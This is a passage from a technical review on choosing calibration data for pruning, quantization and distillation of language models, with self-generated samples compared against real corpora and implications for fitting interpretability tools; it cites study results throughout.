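Engineers have used self-sampling to compress models as well as to interpret them. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Both introduce errors, which engineers limit by using calibration data. They can then run the same tests on the compressed model and the original, which is a more direct check than any available for an SAE.

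### What compression methods take from the text

Most of these methods compress one weight matrix at a time, and Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, set out the objective they share. Let $W$ be the original matrix, $\hat W$ the compressed one, and $X$ the inputs that the matrix receives on the calibration data, with one column for each token. The goal is to find the $\hat W$ that minimises

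$$\lVert WX - \hat WX \rVert^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\left[(W-\hat W)\,XX^\top\,(W-\hat W)^\top\right]$$

The right-hand side comes from multiplying out the square. The calibration text affects it only through $XX^\top$, which measures how large each input is and how each pair of inputs varies together. Two texts with the same $XX^\top$ would give the same compressed matrix, even if one were coherent and the other gibberish.

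GPTQ, a quantization method, rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts those it hasn't yet rounded to offset the error. SparseGPT prunes in a similar way, deleting some weights and adjusting the rest. Both compute the adjustments from the inverse of $XX^\top$.

Wanda, another pruning method, is simpler. It gives each weight the score $|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert$, where $X_j$ holds the values of input $j$ on every token, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Wanda uses only the diagonal of $XX^\top$, whose entries are $\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, so it ignores how inputs vary together. AWQ, another quantization method, uses the average size of each input to decide which weights to scale up before rounding, so that those weights lose less precision.

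The mixture of text can affect which weights Wanda deletes. Suppose an output is $0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2$ and Wanda must delete one of the two weights. The typical sizes of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 1 on prose, and 1 and 4 on code. On prose, the weights' scores are 1.0 and 0.3, so Wanda deletes the second. On code, the scores are 0.5 and 1.2, so it deletes the first. If code makes up less than about 43% of the tokens, Wanda deletes the second weight. Samples with 10% code would therefore give the same result as training text with 20%.

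SparseGPT is more sensitive because it also changes the surviving weight. After deleting the second weight, the best value for the first is

$$0.5 + 0.3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2]}{\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]}$$

The fraction is the slope of a least-squares line that predicts $x_2$ from $x_1$. If the two inputs rise together in prose but not in code, the slope changes with the share of code, as it did for the straight line fitted to a curve.

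Some lenses use similar statistics. For example, a ridge regression from a middle layer to the final one needs only $XX^\top$ and the corresponding products of inputs and targets. An SAE depends on much more. Suppose the activations $h$ on one text are always $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ or $(0,-1)$, equally often, and the activations on another are the same four points rotated by 45 degrees. The average of $hh^\top$ is identical for the two texts, so GPTQ and SparseGPT would give the same result with either. An SAE would learn features along the axes from the first text and along the diagonals from the second. A model's own samples can therefore work well for compression and still give an SAE badly wrong features.

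### Five models compressed on their own text

Williams and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison. They used AWQ and GPTQ to store weights in 4 bits, and SparseGPT and Wanda to delete two of every four weights. Besides each model's own samples, C4, WikiText and Cosmopedia, they tried tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. They drew five calibration sets of 128 examples from each source and measured average accuracy on ten tasks, mostly tests of commonsense reasoning. The results for SparseGPT, in percent, were:

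| Model | Uncompressed | Own text | C4 | WikiText | Cosmopedia | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60.7 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 43.4 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 65.8 | 56.4 | 54.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 50.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 57.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 50.9 | 47.3 |

Across all four methods, the models' own text matched or beat both Cosmopedia and random tokens in 17 of 20 cases. The three exceptions came from quantizing Mistral or Llama. For Gemma, Phi-2 and OPT, the models' own text also matched or beat the better of two real-text datasets, C4 and WikiText, in 11 of 12 cases. For Mistral and Llama, it never did, though it sometimes came within 0.1 points.

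Phi-2 gained the most from its own text, scoring 2.1 points higher than with C4 when pruned with SparseGPT. The standard deviation across calibration sets was 0.3 points for both text sources, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Since Phi-2 was trained partly on text written by GPT-3.5, C4 may be an especially poor substitute for its training data. But Cosmopedia, which is also synthetic, did worse than C4, so text doesn't work better than C4 just because a language model wrote it.

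OPT is the only one of the five models whose developers trained it entirely on publicly available datasets. With all four methods, own text and C4 scored within 0.1 points of each other on OPT. Both may therefore be decent substitutes for OPT's training data, but Williams and colleagues didn't sample from the actual training mixture of OPT or any other model, so C4 and WikiText were substitutes for P too. Own text may beat C4 because it is closer to P or because it is better for these tasks, and it may be closer to P even where it loses, as it did by a point for Llama.

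Sampling settings mattered little within a sensible range. On Gemma and Phi-2, plain sampling at temperature 1 came within 0.5 points of the best temperature schedule. Keeping the temperature low throughout did substantially worse for pruning, while starting high and then using a moderate temperature did slightly better for Gemma.

Fewer samples may also be enough when the text is the model's own. Pruning Phi-2 with SparseGPT gave 54.5% accuracy using 16 of the model's own samples and 54.3% using 128 C4 passages. One plausible reason is that the model's samples are less varied, so a few are enough to estimate $XX^\top$ well. If so, using them would save an engineer computing time, but a researcher might miss the model's less common features.

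### Why pruning is the more informative test

The choice of text affected quantization much less than pruning. For Gemma, the gap between the best and worst of the five sources was 0.6 points with AWQ and 2.0 with GPTQ, compared with 3.2 with Wanda and 7.5 with SparseGPT. Random tokens were unlike anything Gemma had learned to predict, with a perplexity above four million. Yet quantizing Phi-2 with random tokens instead of C4 lowered accuracy by less than a point with either AWQ or GPTQ. Mistral quantized with GPTQ scored 66.0% using random tokens and 65.9% using its own text.

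If gibberish is nearly good enough, the success of self-sampled text is little evidence that it resembles P. Gibberish does well partly because 4-bit quantization does little damage. Phi-2 lost 1.1 points when Williams and colleagues quantized it with GPTQ and C4, so better text could have recovered at most about a point. It lost 11.5 points when they pruned it with SparseGPT and C4.

Williams and Aletras had found the same pattern in an earlier study that used only real text. They compressed nine models with four methods, using ten calibration sets from each of five sources, which gave 1,800 compressed models. The best and worst of a model's 50 calibration sets differed in average accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points with GPTQ and by 2.4 to 4.8 points with SparseGPT. Accuracy on individual tasks varied more, even between sets drawn from the same corpus. With SparseGPT and different samples of C4,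 LLaMA 7B scored from 66.4% to 73.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

Their results also cast doubt on the idea that calibration data is good because it resembles P. With SparseGPT, RedPajama did worse than C4 and RefinedWeb, two filtered web corpora, at all three LLaMA sizes, even though it is an imitation of LLaMA's training set and so should have been the best of the five sources. RedPajama includes code and scientific papers, which probably do little to preserve performance on commonsense questions.

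### A model with public training data

In *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models*, Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2024) compared five sources of calibration data for pruning DCLM-7B: the model's public training corpus, three other corpora, and text the model had written. The comparison with training data is impossible for a closed-data model. They averaged each result over 20 random draws of the calibration data.

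The training corpus worked best of the four real corpora, followed by C4, SlimPajama (a cleaned version of RedPajama), and Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues found the same order when they measured how many three-word sequences each corpus shared with the training corpus. They conclude that similarity to the training data matters more than text quality.

They then pruned Llama models with the same corpora. Meta hadn't trained these models on the DCLM corpus, so it should have lost its special advantage. It didn't, as the average accuracies for Wanda at 60% sparsity (with 60% of the weights deleted) show:

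| Calibration text | DCLM-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM corpus | 64.4 | 55.1 | 60.8 |
| C4 | 63.9 | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| SlimPajama | 63.4 | 54.4 | 60.3 |
| Wikipedia | 62.1 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| The model's own text | 64.7 | 55.3 | 60.9 |

The four corpora ranked in the same order in every test on a Llama model at this sparsity, including the tests with two other pruning methods and the one on Llama 3 8B. The DCLM corpus's lead over C4 was only slightly smaller on Llama 2 7B than on DCLM-7B. Most of the DCLM corpus's advantage therefore seems to come from being good text for these tasks, or from resembling web text in general, and little from being DCLM-7B's own training data.

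On DCLM-7B, the model's own text did better than the real training corpus by 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on the pruning method, but with Wanda at 50% and 65% sparsity the two were within 0.03 points of each other. If the model's own text helped only by imitating the training corpus, it could not have done better than that corpus. Ji and colleagues suggest that the corpus contains patterns the model never learned well, and that calibrating on these gives wrong estimates of which weights are important.

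That may be right. If so, a model's own text would be better for compression but worse for some interpretability research, because a researcher may also want to describe how the model handles text it has learned poorly.

The samples in this experiment were also deliberately unrepresentative. Ji and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, chose from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, penalised repetition and discarded the 20% of samples with the highest perplexity. Each sample began with a few tokens from a real document. Openings of one to four tokens worked better than the BOS token alone, and performance declined gradually as the openings got longer. The source of the openings hardly mattered, since text with openings from Wikipedia, the worst of the real corpora, did about as well as text with openings from the training corpus.

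Ji and colleagues used Min-K%++ to support the claim that a model's own text resembles its training data. Min-K%++ is a method for detecting whether a model trained on a given passage. It measures how probable the passage's least expected tokens are under the model, relative to the alternatives. The model's own text scored higher than C4, SlimPajama and Wikipedia. But any text sampled at a low temperature from a model's 50 most likely tokens will score well on such a test, for the same reason that low perplexity on a model's own samples is uninformative.

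In their experiments, increasing the calibration data from 64 examples to 2,048 changed average accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points and didn't close the gaps between corpora. This agrees closely with the theory, because a larger sample from the wrong distribution still has the wrong $XX^\top$.

### Skills hidden by average accuracy

Most of these studies measure commonsense reasoning, which survives pruning fairly well with almost any text. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, scored four kinds of skill separately. After deleting 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights with SparseGPT, they calculated the share of the original model's score that remained:

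| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 61% | 84% | 0.4% | 14% |
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 46% | 82% | 20% | 52% |
| Own text, Williams and colleagues' method | 57% | 84% | 26% | 19% |
| Own text, Ji and colleagues' method | 56% | 85% | 19% | 17% |
| Own text, prompted by skill | 56% | 86% | 47% | 39% |
| Equal mixture of four kinds of real text | 60% | 85% | 52% | 38% |

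"General" covers trivia questions and predicting the last word of a passage. Pruning with C4 destroyed nearly all the model's ability to write code, while pruning with the model's own text preserved about a quarter of it, even though the two gave similar results on commonsense tasks.

Llama's own text probably did better because the model writes some code unprompted. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study that pruned models with their own text, found that the samples were often code and raised the concern that this would make them less useful for English tasks. If Llama's training data contains more code than C4 does, self-sampling captures something about P here that the standard substitute misses.

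Still, compression using ordinary self-generated samples removed three-quarters of the coding ability and four-fifths of the mathematical ability. Xu and colleagues instead prompted the model to write text for each of the four skills, kept passages whose perplexity fell in a range typical of that skill, and preferred passages that added new phrases. The resulting text worked nearly as well as the mixture of real text on Llama and slightly better on Qwen2.5 7B. Sampling equally from the four kinds of prompted text, without the other two steps, produced only a small part of the gain over ordinary self-generated samples.

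This method uses outside information, because someone has to list the skills in advance and the perplexity ranges come from public datasets. It moves the calibration data closer to D without making it a better copy of P. A researcher fitting an SAE could do the same for subjects known to matter, but not for features nobody suspects exist.

The results also depend on the pruning method. With Wanda, all the mixtures and single sources in the main comparison kept between 34% and 38% of Llama's performance, averaged over the four skills. With SparseGPT, they kept between 40% and 59%. Xu and colleagues point out that SparseGPT uses the text twice, to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest, but they note that the wider range doesn't prove this is the cause.

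Quantization may also affect individual skills more than it affects average scores. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, quantized two instruction-tuned models to 4 bits. Calibrating on questions about code instead of on WikiText raised coding scores by 4 to 9 points, and calibrating on mathematics questions raised mathematics scores by 5 to 7.

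Those gains are hard to interpret because the coding scores were erratic. Llama 3 8B's coding score with AWQ rose from 38.7% to 44.6% when the calibration data changed to questions about code, but it reached 46.4% when He and colleagues merely reduced the number of calibration examples from 128 to 16. The experiment gives some reason to think that the choice of text affects quantization, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

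He and colleagues also tested Ji and colleagues' method of using the model's own text. With SparseGPT on Llama 3 8B, it beat C4 by 0.9 points on commonsense, 0.2 on mathematics and less than 0.1 on code. Choosing real passages from different clusters in the model's activation space did slightly better on all three. The same selection would work on a large pool of a model's own samples, but it would change how often each kind of activation appears, as choosing activations for diversity did in the SAE experiments.

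### Pruning reasoning models on their own traces

The strongest results for on-policy text come from reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) used SparseGPT to prune Qwen3 models and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. It compared C4, mathematics or coding problems, and the same problems with the model's own reasoning added as calibration data. With C4, accuracy often collapsed at 40–50% sparsity, and Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy fell to zero at 40%. Using the problems alone prevented part of the loss, and adding the model's reasoning prevented the most. Models with 14 billion or more parameters lost less accuracy when pruned but still benefited.

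The size of the effect makes sense because $XX^\top$ depends on the calibration text. *OBC-Prune* (2026) observes that a reasoning model's chain of thought is far longer than its prompt, whereas generic corpora consist mostly of prompt-like text. Calibrating on C4 therefore measures how much each weight matters for computations quite different from those the model performs when reasoning.

These traces are useful because they match D, the text the pruned model will process. The results don't show that the traces resemble P, or that the model has to have written them, since another model's solutions might exercise the same weights. Two papers with the main title *Think Before You Prune* are relevant to how traces should be collected. In the one on self-generated calibration data (2025), a model's own traces gave the best results on every benchmark except the AIME mathematics competition. Removing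 the thinking and keeping only the answers eliminated the advantage over an existing mathematics dataset, so much of the benefit comes from the long reasoning.

Using every trace isn't necessarily best either. *OBC-Prune* describes later work that improved on plain self-sampling by selecting traces for difficulty and length. Selecting an SAE's training text this way would change which features the dictionary tends to learn, so a researcher would need to decide whether easy problems belong in D.

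The other *Think Before You Prune* (2025), on removing whole components from reasoning models, found that traces become outdated as pruning proceeds. Accuracy dropped sharply at about 40% sparsity when all the calibration data came from the unpruned model. The paper proposes having the partly pruned model rewrite its traces at set stages while the prompts stay fixed. This risks compounding errors, as in model collapse, but keeps the calibration data consistent with the pruned model's behavior. An interpretability tool fitted before fine-tuning or compression might become outdated in the same way, and generating fresh samples to refit it would take little compute.

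### How far the evidence carries over

*LLM-QAT* is the closest parallel to fitting a lens. It continues to train a quantized model on text generated by the original model. As with the tuned lens, the training target is the original model's full probability distribution over each next token. Using the sampled tokens as targets instead lowered average accuracy from 63.1% to 62.4%.

With 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, LLaMA 7B averaged 63.1% across eight tasks after training on its own text, compared with 61.5% for C4 and about 58% for Wikipedia text. The original model averaged 66.2%. Nearly all of the lead over C4 came from BoolQ, where the model scored 72.9% with its own text and about 61.5% with C4. The averages on the other seven tasks were almost equal, at 61.7% and 61.5%. BoolQ was also one of the most variable tasks in Williams and Aletras' experiments, so the lead may not be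 reliable. The text used for the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models came from the 7-billion-parameter model, so those results don't test self-sampling.

Testing a model on text from the same source as its training text can be misleading. Training on Wikipedia roughly halved the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, to well below the original model's, but its accuracy on the tasks fell.

Compression experiments provide hardly any evidence about rare features, even when they use real text. A standard calibration set has 262,144 tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in a million would be absent from about three-quarters of such sets if its activations were independent. Because calibration sets of real text usually lack the feature too, omitting it from the model's own samples could hardly make the compressed model worse by comparison. An SAE is trained on hundreds of times more text,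 so samples that omit the feature could harm it far more.

The scores are also insensitive to such losses. If pruning destroyed a mechanism that the model needs for one question in a thousand, average accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the usual variation between calibration sets. Even Xu and colleagues' four skills are broad compared with most features researchers hope to find.

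Compression experiments could provide better evidence if researchers measured something closer to what interpretability tools are used for. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) investigates whether adding questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to C4 makes it easier to detect lies in a pruned model. Researchers could run a similar experiment on Olmo 3 by pruning one copy with the model's published training data and another with text sampled from the model, then checking which of the original model's probes and SAE features still work in each copy. Differences between the copies would reveal mechanisms that the samples don't activate, including ones that have no visible effect on average accuracy.

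## Distilling and inverting models without their training data

Quantization and pruning leave most of a model's learned structure in place. Distillation instead trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. This asks more of the inputs, because whatever the student learns about the teacher has to come through them. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, write the goal as

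$$\min_{S}\; \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\big)$$

where $p_T(x)$ and $p_S(x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible answer for input $x$. The teacher supplies the answers, so nobody has to label the inputs. In data-free distillation, the engineer also has to do without the teacher's training data and find the inputs some other way.

### Images reconstructed from a classifier

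The first successes came from image classifiers. An engineer starts with random pixels and adjusts them by gradient descent until the teacher confidently assigns them to a chosen class. Yin and colleagues trained a student only on such images, using a teacher that was 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The student reached 13.6% accuracy, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. Penalising unnatural pixel patterns, as the earlier method DeepDream does, raised the student's accuracy to 30.0%.

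Their own method, DeepInversion, exploits a feature of most image networks called batch normalisation. These networks rescale the activations at each layer using their mean and variance. During training they keep running averages of both, which anyone who downloads the weights also receives. DeepInversion penalises images whose activations have the wrong averages:

$$R(\hat x) = \sum_\ell \lVert \mu_\ell(\hat x) - \mu_\ell \rVert + \sum_\ell \lVert \sigma^2_\ell(\hat x) - \sigma^2_\ell \rVert$$

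Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma^2_\ell$ are the stored mean and variance for layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell(\hat x)$ and $\sigma^2_\ell(\hat x)$ are those of a batch of synthetic images. With this penalty the student reached 91.4%. Adding images on which the student and the teacher still disagreed brought it to 93.3%.

ImageNet, with a thousand classes, was harder. The teacher was 77.3% accurate, and students with the same architecture trained for 90 passes through each set of images:

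| Images | Number | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
| Photographs from another collection, MS COCO | 127,000 | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 68.0% |
| Samples from BigGAN, an image generator | 215,000 | 64.0% |

A longer run with extra augmentation raised the DeepInversion student to 73.8%, but Yin and colleagues report no equally long run for the other image sources. Under the same training conditions, real photographs from a collection other than the teacher's training data worked better than images reconstructed from the teacher. MS COCO is analogous here to a public web corpus for language models.

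*ZeroQ* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2020) matched the same kind of stored statistics to make synthetic images for quantization, then used them to set the range of each layer's activations and decide which layers needed more bits. For the compact network MobileNetV2, accuracy was 66.7% with random noise, 68.8% with the synthetic images and 69.1% with real training images. The synthetic images closed about nine-tenths of the gap between noise and real images. For the larger ResNet50, they closed about seven-tenths of a gap of only half a point.

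Neither method is strictly free of training data, since the stored means and variances were computed from it. Language models rarely store similar statistics. Transformers normalise each token's vector using that vector's own statistics, computed afresh each time, so the weights contain no record of average activations. A developer who can't release a corpus could still publish the means and covariances of the activations it produces. These would be nearly enough to run GPTQ or SparseGPT, but not to fit an SAE.

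### Why language models write their own inputs

Gradient descent can change a pixel's value in small steps, but it can't change a token this way because tokens are discrete. It can instead adjust the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification* (2020) did this for BERT, in what it describes as the first data-free distillation of a language model. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any words. Optimising inputs is also slow. The survey *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2021) points out that each synthetic image takes hundreds or thousands of gradient steps, and that engineers can't tell whether the images are useful until they have trained a student model on them.

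Later work had a language model write the inputs instead because, as *Data-Free Distillation of Language Model by Text-to-Text Transfer* (2023) explains, inversion isn't guaranteed to produce valid text. Text written by a language model can still be nonsensical. In one example from *Prompting to Distill* (2022), the teacher was 94% confident that a garbled passage about an Iowa car plant described a company. The teachers in this work were mostly classifiers, which can't generate text, so a separate model had to write the inputs. A generative language model can both write the inputs and serve as the teacher, as in LLM-QAT, and sampling from it requires no gradients.

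### Copying BERT with nonsense

A student can learn a surprising amount from inputs that resemble nothing in P. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed this while studying how someone might steal a commercial model. They sent queries to versions of BERT fine-tuned for various tasks, then fine-tuned the public version of BERT on the answers. Some queries were strings of random words. Others used real sentences or paragraphs from Wikipedia, with nonsensical questions where the task needed one. With as many queries as the original had training examples, the results on real test data were:

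| Task | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1 score) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |

With ten times as many queries, the random-word copy reached 85.8 on the last task. But training on random words failed altogether on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

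The copies agreed with the original more on real questions than on nonsense, even though they had learned from nonsense. For the passage task, the random-word copy's agreement score was 78.1 on real questions and 50.5 on new random ones. This is partly because the original's answers to nonsense are largely arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the original that differed only in random seed, and the agreement score among them was 90.4 on real questions but only 41.2 on random ones. The copies improved when the researchers kept only the queries on which the five versions agreed most.

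This is partly encouraging for self-sampling, since a model's own samples are far more realistic than random words. But the copies had the large advantage of starting from the pretrained BERT, which already represented English well, so they only had to learn a task. Most interpretability tools lack that advantage. When Krishna and colleagues used a small network without pretraining, it scored 79.5 when trained on real inputs labelled by the original model, and 55.9 when trained on random words. An SAE starts from random weights and has to learn its whole dictionary from the calibration data, so it's closer to the small network than to BERT.

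### Information that readers can't see

A teacher's outputs can also carry information that isn't visible in them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts from the same model as the teacher and never sees the instruction, but it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

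Researchers have disputed how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which takes less compute and restricts each update to a few directions (the number of directions is its "rank"), and was strongest at intermediate ranks. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a student named the wolf 9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in fine-tuning and 13% of the time with no system prompt.

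When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks vanished, and transfer became stronger as rank decreased. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, the lowest-rank student named the cat 87% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned student 3%. Full fine-tuning passed on the preference when there was far more data. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, but it depends heavily on how the student is trained.

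A shared starting point explains why it can happen at all. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix that says how the outputs on some input respond to small changes in the weights. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between that step and the direction of the teacher is

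$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, prove a related result for the student's predictions in an idealised case with one step of training. They study a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with extra outputs that received no training. A student that learns only to copy those extra outputs on images of pure noise recognises digits far better than chance. With only three extra outputs, its accuracy passes 50%, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Noise works better than structured images. Li and colleagues explain that structured images exercise only a few of the network's internal directions, which may not be the ones that matter for digits, while noise exercises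 all of them a little.

So reading a model's samples isn't enough to determine what they contain. But the effect only weakly supports fitting tools on them, because it relies on the student starting as a near-copy of the teacher, and most probes, lenses and SAEs don't start that way. If a cat-loving model writes lists of numbers, the effect gives no reason to expect that an SAE fitted on its activations for those lists would gain a feature for cats. A tool that starts as a fine-tuned copy of the studied model might behave differently.

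### Matching outputs with different internals

Even a student model that matches its teacher's outputs perfectly might compute them differently. Nielsen and Marconato (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs doesn't guarantee that their internal representations are similar. Their similarity measure already ignores differences that don't affect the outputs, such as a rotation that the next layer undoes. The proof covers a family of models that includes ordinary language models, and they also found trained image classifiers with similar outputs but dissimilar representations.

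Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the twelve-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model distilled from it. They examined two well-studied circuits, which are groups of components that together perform one task. One circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" with the name that appeared only once. GPT-2 got 94.8% of these right, while DistilGPT-2 got 35.2%, worse than guessing between the two names. No component in DistilGPT-2 did the job of the ones GPT-2 relies on.

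The other circuit, which ensures that the model gives a war that began in 1732 a later end year, survived distillation. DistilGPT-2 was 87.3% accurate, compared with GPT-2's 94.0%, and the component that compares the years had moved from the tenth of twelve layers to the fifth of six. Its attention pattern had an average correlation of 0.945 with the original's.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also ran both models' activations through SAEs fitted on GPT-2 and correlated each feature's activity in the two models. The score was about 0.09 when they compared the sixth layer of each model. When they compared layers at the same relative depth, it was about 0.53 for middle and late layers but close to zero for the first pair.

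These differences have more than one cause. DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as GPT-2 and about 50% higher perplexity, so it doesn't match the teacher's outputs especially well. But its developers initialized it with every other layer of GPT-2, which should have made the two models more alike. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) gives more direct evidence that matching a teacher's outputs doesn't determine the student's internals. It adds a training term that pushes the student's components to behave like the teacher's, and students trained this way outperform those that copy only outputs.

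Training an open student on a model's samples and interpreting the student therefore doesn't solve the problem of closed data, because the student may lack the mechanism in question or implement it in a different part of the network. Self-sampling avoids this risk because the tool reads the original model's activations. But although successful distillation on generated text shows that the text conveys what the model does, the text may not exercise every mechanism the model has.

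### What samples reveal about the training data

A researcher might try to recover P itself instead of building a substitute for it. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could extract hundreds of exact training passages from a language model. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted such passages at scale from deployed commercial systems despite their safeguards. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that some open-weight models have memorised certain copyrighted books almost completely.

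These passages make poor calibration data. A thousand passages of 100 tokens would come to only 100,000 tokens, a thousandth of what Cho and colleagues used for most of their SAEs. The passages are also unrepresentative. Models memorise more of what their training data repeats, so a collection of extracted passages would reflect duplication as much as it reflects typical training text. Larger models memorise more than smaller ones, and among similar languages, models tend to memorise more in those with less training text.

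Researchers can also mistake good prediction for memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a training passage does not prove memorization without a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. In one of its tests, capable models reproduced both kinds of text at essentially the same rate, because they were copying text already in the prompt. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes looser criteria based on edit distance or similarity of meaning, like the one Barbero and colleagues used on post-training data.

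Samples are more informative about broad proportions. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) drew 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each of many models, prompting each with only the BOS token at temperature 1, and used a language model to sort the texts by type. Among models with known training mixtures, the share of web text in the samples correlated strongly with its share in the training data ($r = 0.916$). Correlations for finer features of style were weaker. Models trained on a larger share of web text therefore tend to generate a larger share of it, but the two shares could still differ in every model.

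Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, compared the proportions themselves. They sampled from eight models with documented training mixtures and ran a classifier over the results. Since the classifier confuses some categories, they first measured its errors on labelled text. If $C_{ij}$ is the average probability it gives to category $j$ for text that really belongs to $i$, and $\pi$ is the true mixture of the samples, then its average output should be $C^\top \pi$. They chose the mixture that best reproduced the output they observed. Their score is one minus the total variation distance between that mixture and the documented one:

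| Categories | Models | Overlap with documented mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 broad sources | OLMo 1B, LLaMA 7B and 65B | 94–95% |
| 6 broad sources | Amber | 79% |
| 17 parts of the Pile | GPT-Neo 2.7B, Pythia 2.8B and 12B | 62–66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30% |

Meta reported that about 82% of LLaMA's training mixture was web text, so a guess of "all web" would already score about 82%, which makes the top row less impressive. The finer categories are a better test. Taken at face value, a score of 66% puts Pythia 12B's samples at least 0.34 from the Pile in total variation distance, since sorting documents into categories can only reduce the distance. Some of that distance may come from the measurement rather than the model, because seventeen overlapping categories are hard to tell apart and Luo and colleagues left out five parts of the Pile for copyright reasons.

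The method also assumes that the code a model generates resembles the code it was trained on, and that the same is true of every other category of text. This assumption is convenient for estimating the proportions of each category, but it is one of the main uncertainties when fitting an SAE to generated text.

Such estimates can't be used to correct a model's samples by reweighting them, because they describe the mixture of the samples, errors included. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes an independent source, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and which developers publish with the model's weights. Developers build it by merging frequent strings of characters, so its contents reflect the mixture of text they used. Someone could estimate that mixture and reweight the samples to match, though developers may build a tokenizer on a different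 mixture from the one used in pretraining.

### Selecting public documents from a change in weights

Morris and colleagues propose a rival to self-sampling that generates no inputs. They search a public corpus for documents that would have changed the model in the way its real training data did. The method, called SELECT, needs the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta_f$. Any document $x$ would, in one training step, move the original weights in some direction $u(x)$. SELECT looks for documents whose steps point towards the final weights, as measured by

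$$u(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

SELECT builds the set one document at a time, taking account of the combined direction of those already chosen. Taking the highest-scoring documents all at once works badly because they tend to be near-duplicates. SELECT also repeats the calculation at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights, since a document that helps at the start of training may not help later. To keep the computation manageable, it uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses each to 4,096 numbers. For classifiers, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

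In the main experiments, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. They then chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000 and trained a fresh copy on those:

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of subject) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
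| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

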